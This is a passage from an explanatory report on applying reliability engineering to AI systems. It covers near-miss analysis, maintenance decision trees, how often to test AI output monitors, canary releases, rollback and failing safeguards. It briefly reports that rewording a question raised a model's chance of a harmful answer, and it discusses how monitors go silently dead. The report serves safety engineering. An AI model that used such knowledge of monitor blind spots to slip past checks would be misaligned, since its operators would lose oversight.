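Both methods assume that future requests will resemble the test set. Angell and colleagues found that this assumption can be fragile even when requests are reworded without changing their meaning. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from less than 1 in a million to 19%. They could still predict the highest risk among unseen requests from a sample of 30%, but they had divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both the sample and the unseen requests. Real users may ask about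 something entirely new. The unsafe version also requires access to the model's weights, so in practice only developers and users of open models can use it.

These methods produce forecasts, with a lead time as long as the developer is willing to delay the release. They can't predict which day or conversation the failure will happen in. Google's disk records had a similar limit.

### Does reliability engineering carry over to AI?

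In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose managing AI with prognostics and health management, the discipline used to forecast the motor winding's failure. They divide an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people, and look for ways each can fail. They describe AI as a "better than new" system because each repair is meant to leave it better than the original. They think it can still age quickly, as the world comes to differ from its training data.

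The framework uses familiar measures such as the mean time between failures, and the researchers apply it to status records from platforms such as OpenAI's. Status records are a good source of data on outages but contain little information about wrong answers. If a service goes down twice in 60 days, its mean time between outages is 30 days, however many wrong answers it gives while running. Mishra and colleagues also use the bathtub curve, although few machines follow it.

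Borth, Tiemann and Barbini make a more specific proposal in *Meets Expectations*, a paper from the 2026 European conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society. They monitor the cameras and software that automated vehicles use to detect pedestrians. They argue that conventional health indicators may be obsolete for such systems because performance depends so heavily on circumstances. A scratched lens makes pedestrians harder to detect, but if the weather improves at the same time, the detection rate may not fall.

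They therefore compare the detection rate with the rate expected in the current conditions. A probabilistic model combines rain, fog, scratches on the lens, image contrast and the known abilities of the software, and estimates which best explains a shortfall. The vehicle has no list of the pedestrians who were really there, but it can check its detections in hindsight. For example, if it first detects someone at 10 meters whom it should have detected at 20, that indicates a problem.

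Borth and colleagues can also forecast the risk of missing a pedestrian. They estimate how scratched the lens is now, project the damage forward and factor in the weather expected next season. This is a convincing use of the old methods, because a lens wears out. The software that interprets the image doesn't wear out, but it may become outdated when a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads. The researchers note that this failure can't show until the system encounters one.

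A warning indicator needs a measurable condition that develops between the cause and the failure. None developed in the case of Claude Code, but one can when queues grow, errors accumulate in an agent's notes or a chip slowly fails. The fact that software doesn't wear out is only weak evidence against such indicators, since most aircraft parts have no wear-out age either.

Frequent updates are a more serious problem. Anthropic made its three harmful changes to Claude Code within six weeks, while airlines had years to collect data on the same part. Pan and colleagues believe the established methods still provide a usable foundation, but they accept that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, documents or tools change. They propose to treat every update as a repair, record exactly what changed, retest the affected parts and compare the failure rate before and after. This is sound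 practice, but it doesn't predict what an update will do.

Pan and colleagues also concede that records of AI failures usually lack a denominator. A database may contain 500 incidents involving agents, but nobody knows whether they come from a million tasks or a billion. They recommend using such reports to learn about causes rather than to calculate failure rates.

Their own analysis of automated cars shows how much a denominator matters. From December 2017 to November 2019, companies testing such cars in California had to report every disengagement, an occasion on which the car left automated mode, along with the miles driven:

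| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | No clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | Down 7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | Down 14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | No clear change |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, so a ranking by count alone would have put it last. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest recording hours of work or the number of tool calls instead of miles. Few organizations publish these figures.

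### Learning from near misses

A disengagement can be a near miss, an event in which something went wrong but a safeguard prevented harm. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so people can learn from them sooner.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has applied this idea since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which reviews events at nuclear plants and assesses how close each came to damaging the reactor core. Analysts take the failures that happened as given, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

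The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 shows what such a program can offer. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recognized the problem in time. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island melted part of the core. The Davis-Besse event had revealed a weakness that other plants shared, although nobody could have used it to predict the date of the later accident.

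An AI operator could do the same calculation. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong customer's records, and the permission system fails to stop it. The only remaining safeguard is a person who has to approve deletions and overlooks 1 mistake in 20. Even if the person catches this one, the event had a 5% chance of ending in harm. With 40 such events a year, the operator should expect about two harmful deletions, and can act before the first.

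Warning indicators are in some ways harder to build for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear plant operators must by law report certain events, analysts have detailed models of how each plant can fail, and the same reactors run for decades. AI operators seldom know how often each of their safeguards fails, or how often two fail together. But a widely used agent may have more near misses in a week than the nuclear industry has in years, so its operator could learn much faster.

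A rise in near misses per unit of work can forecast a higher accident rate, but it may only mean that people have become better at noticing near misses. The count also depends on a safeguard catching the problem. Pan and colleagues point out that disengagement counts leave out hazards that the car handled badly without anyone taking over. Similarly, an agent's wrong answer isn't counted as a near miss if no check examines it.

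## Limiting the harm when no warning is possible

For many of the failures described so far, no indicator could have given a warning. Maintenance engineers have the same problem with some equipment. When no inspection can catch a failure as it develops, they test whether it has already happened, redesign the equipment, or accept the failure if its consequences are small.

### Choosing between a test, a redesign and doing nothing

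The decision tree in the Department of the Army's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) for Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2003), a manual for military facilities, starts with two questions: whether operators would notice the failure in normal use, and whether it could do serious harm, such as injuring someone or breaking environmental law. If the failure is hidden, the second question covers the harm it could do in combination with another failure, since a dead smoke detector hurts nobody until there is a fire.

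Engineers then go through the usual preventive tasks, from lubrication to replacement at a fixed age. If none of them works, the options are roughly these:

| | Could do serious harm | Only costs money or interrupts work |
|---|---|---|
| **People notice the failure** | Redesign is mandatory | Repair it when it happens, or redesign if that is cheaper |
| **The failure is hidden** | Test for it regularly; redesign is mandatory if tests don't reduce the risk enough | Test for it if that pays; otherwise redesign or accept it |

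NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, likewise allows engineers to do nothing only in the right-hand column.

Suppose the company with the document assistant now lets it email documents to staff. The company has also added a nightly backup and a checker, a small program that compares each file the assistant cites with the newest version. Four failures could then happen without warning:

| Failure | Would staff notice? | Serious harm? | Response |
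|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator deletes the search index, and every search returns an error | Yes | No | Rebuild the index when it happens |
| The assistant emails someone's medical certificate to a whole department | Yes | Yes | Redesign, so that it can email only the person who asked |
| The checker stops comparing versions | No | No | Plant an outdated file regularly and see whether the checker flags it |
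| The nightly backup stops working | No | Yes, if a disk then fails and destroys records the company must keep by law | Restore a file from the backup regularly |

The outdated travel deadline doesn't fit this tree well. The employee doesn't notice the mistake, which puts it in the hidden branch, but that branch is for failures that do no harm until something else goes wrong. A wrong deadline alone can make her lose the claim.

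The older logic in the Army Materiel Command's *Guide to Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1985) handles this case better, because engineers ask whether a failure is critical before asking whether anyone can detect it. If a critical failure has no warning signs, is unrelated to age and goes unnoticed, they must choose between a regular test and a redesign. For the travel deadline, the test could be to ask the assistant a question with a known answer every day. A redesign could limit the assistant to deadlines from a table that the personnel department maintains.

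Mandatory redesign can't fully solve the problem for language models, because nobody can redesign one so that it never gives a wrong answer. Army Materiel Command concedes that a redesign may be too expensive or technically impossible, in which case engineers go back to the first question and look for another solution. DoD also lists changes to training and operating procedures among the possible responses. A company that uses someone else's model can redesign only what surrounds it, and the most effective change is often to give the system fewer permissions.

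### How often to test a monitor

Regular tests limit how long a failure can stay hidden. In *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of the ways a complex industrial system can fail are hidden, so such tests are a large part of maintenance.

Suppose a monitor fails on average once in M days, and its operator tests it every T days. The chance that it fails between two tests is about T/M. If it does, the failure comes on average halfway through the interval, so the monitor is dead for half of it. Multiplying the two gives

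share of time the monitor is dead ≈ T / (2M)

If M is 400 days and the operator can tolerate 1%, then T = 2 × 400 × 0.01 = 8 days. When a test finds the monitor dead, the operator also knows to recheck all of the system's outputs since the last successful test.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the same formula by averaging the chance that a safety device has already failed over the interval between tests. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for AI because an update to the model or harness can break a monitor. The operator should therefore also test the monitor after every update. The formula also assumes that T is much smaller than M. When the two are equal, it gives 50%, but the true figure is 37%.

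Repairs also take time. If the system keeps running during a two-day repair, the monitor is down for another 2/400 of the time, or 0.5%. The operator could avoid this by pausing the system, but would lose two days of service.

The most dangerous assumption is that the test detects every defect. In the formula from MIT OpenCourseWare, defects that the test doesn't probe add to the monitor's dead time no matter how often the test is run. If there is a 3% chance that the monitor has such a defect, testing every eight days leaves it useless about 4% of the time, and testing every hour would still leave it useless about 3% of the time.

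Tests can also be too frequent. If each one takes the monitor offline for half an hour, the best interval in this example is about four days, which leaves the monitor out of action 1% of the time. Daily tests would raise that to 2.2%. An operator can avoid taking the monitor offline by planting a known bad case in normal traffic.

The 1% limit was arbitrary. Lienhardt and colleagues instead look for the interval that minimizes the combined cost of tests and failures. In a simplified version, suppose a test costs $50, the monitor is needed once every 50 days, and each failure it misses costs $10,000. The total is lowest when

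T = √(2 × 400 × 50 × 50 / 10,000) ≈ 14 days

M is the hardest number to obtain. A company with one monitor that fails about every 400 days will learn very little about M in the first year. If the company has 20 similar monitors, one will fail about every 20 days, and the company can soon make a reasonable estimate.

### Releasing a change to a few users first

Many sudden failures begin with an update. Google's *Canarying Releases* reports that changes to software or settings trigger most of the company's incidents. Google therefore often uses a canary release, which sends a small part of its traffic to the new version for a limited time and compares the results with the old version's. If the new version fails on 20% of its requests but gets only 5% of the traffic, it causes 1% of all requests to fail.

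The harm from a faulty release is

harm = requests exposed per day × extra share that fail × days until someone undoes it

Releasing to 1% of users cuts the first term a hundredfold. Google assumes, as a simplification, that detection takes about as long either way. But a small release produces evidence more slowly, so a subtle fault may take longer to detect.

Suppose an update lowers the share of right answers from 90% to 87%. By the formula for comparing two versions, the company needs to grade about 1,570 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Assume that it already has enough answers from the old version, that it detects the fault once it has 1,570 from the new one, and that grading them and undoing the update takes one more day:

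| Requests per day | Released to | Days until the company undoes it | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Everyone | 1.02 | 3,047 |
| 100,000 | 1% of users | 2.6 | 77 |
| 1,000 | Everyone | 2.6 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 1% of users | 158 | 47 |

The large service reduces the harm about 40-fold. The small one gains little and has to wait five months for an answer, so it would do better to try the update on stored questions first.

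About 47 extra wrong answers are unavoidable in every case, because the company must collect 1,570 answers and the fault causes errors in 3% of them. A staged release reduces only the harm done during the fixed delay for grading and rollback, so it helps most when correct answers arrive late, as they do for a lender. But the lender must then also withhold good updates from most customers for longer.

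That wait also delays good updates. Suppose a good update would correct 1 answer in 1,000. Holding it back from 99% of the large service's users for 2.6 days leaves about 254 wrong answers uncorrected, whereas staging a faulty update prevents about 2,970 wrong answers. If all wrong answers are equally bad, staging is worthwhile only when more than about 1 update in 13 has a fault like this one. If the fault might delete customers' data, staging is worthwhile even when faults are far rarer.

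Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by Waze, the navigation app, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Dauginis and Chen write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of service releases at CloudKitchens go through this process, and they expect it to matter more as AI writes more code. Both figures come from the companies themselves and concern software services in general. Google recommends comparing error codes and response times for its example service, but an AI service also needs its answers graded.

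A canary release also has to be long and varied enough to include the conditions that trigger the fault. A trial of short, uninterrupted sessions would have missed the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning. Staged releases don't protect against changes the operator didn't make, such as a new company rule or a renamed filter in someone else's API.

### Undoing, replacing and stopping

Rolling back to the previous version ends a failure even if nobody yet understands the cause, provided that people know which change to undo. Identifying that change can take much longer than the rollback itself, as it did with the Claude Code bug. Rollback also can't recall an email that an agent has sent or remove false notes from the agent's memory. To clean these up, the operator needs a record of which version produced which output.

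Software can sometimes reject a bad update by itself. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, had an outage in November 2025 after a faulty rollout for the machine learning classifier that helps it detect bots. Under its new procedures, a system that receives data it can't read keeps its old configuration. If it has none, it "fails open" and lets traffic through without the check. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the mistake would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

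This protects against unreadable data, which is a relatively easy case. A classifier that loads normally but misjudges visitors would pass the same check. Failing open also lets bots through. Cloudflare reasonably prefers that to taking its customers' websites offline, but a program that approves bank transfers should stop instead.

A company can also keep using a fixed version of a model, so that it isn't replaced without notice. This would not have helped with Anthropic's three bugs in 2025, which left the weights unchanged. Controlling the harness seems to help, since the 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect customers who used the models directly. But a fixed system also misses improvements, and it can still become outdated as the world changes.

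An independent fallback takes over when the main system fails, though it is often cruder and gives users worse service. Independence is also hard to achieve. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, at least two of three identical safety devices must work. Only 10% of device failures have a shared cause, but these account for about 87% of the time the group is out of action. If the main system is a language model that reads outdated files, a second model reading the same files would be a poor fallback. A list of telephone numbers for the personnel department would be slower to use but would not share that fault.

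Finally, a system can stop or decline to answer when a check fails. How much this reduces service depends almost entirely on the check. Lei's check for faulty chips slowed training by less than 1%, but the confidence score that Venkat and Anjali audited withheld more than a third of the correct answers and fewer than half of the wrong ones. In experiments by Dip and colleagues, withholding suspect tool results nearly eliminated wrong answers, though the agents rarely found the right answer instead. Stopping is a good choice when a person can take over and a wrong answer is much worse than none.

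### When the safeguard is the problem

Every safeguard is another component that can fail, often without anyone noticing, and it can also cause other failures. On December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after the bot-detection outage, Cloudflare had another that lasted about 25 minutes. Like the first, it began with a protective measure, in this case a configuration change meant to guard against a newly discovered security weakness in widely used web software. The Department of the Army notes that maintenance has the same drawback, because each intervention can break something.

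A safeguard doesn't have to be perfect, only to prevent more harm than it causes, but that harm includes the mistakes people stop catching once they have the safeguard. Suppose the document assistant makes 10 serious mistakes a year, and employees who read its answers carefully catch 7 of them. The company installs a checker that catches 9 of the 10 while it works, and the employees stop reading so carefully. If the checker is broken 1% of the time, it catches 8.9 mistakes a year, which is an improvement. If it is broken more than 22% of the time, it catches fewer than 7, and the company would have been better off without it. A checker that fails on average once in 400 days will pass that 22% threshold if tests are more than about 210 days apart.

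So the objection is a good argument against safeguards that nobody tests, and for designing safeguards whose failures are obvious. The Department of the Army suggests such designs as a way to make a hidden failure less dangerous. For example, the harness could send only answers that the checker has approved. If the checker crashed, the assistant would stop answering and employees would complain within minutes. With one crash every 400 days and a two-hour repair, the assistant would be unavailable for an extra 0.02% of the time. But a checker that kept running and approved everything would still go unnoticed, so someone would have to plant an outdated file now and then to test it.
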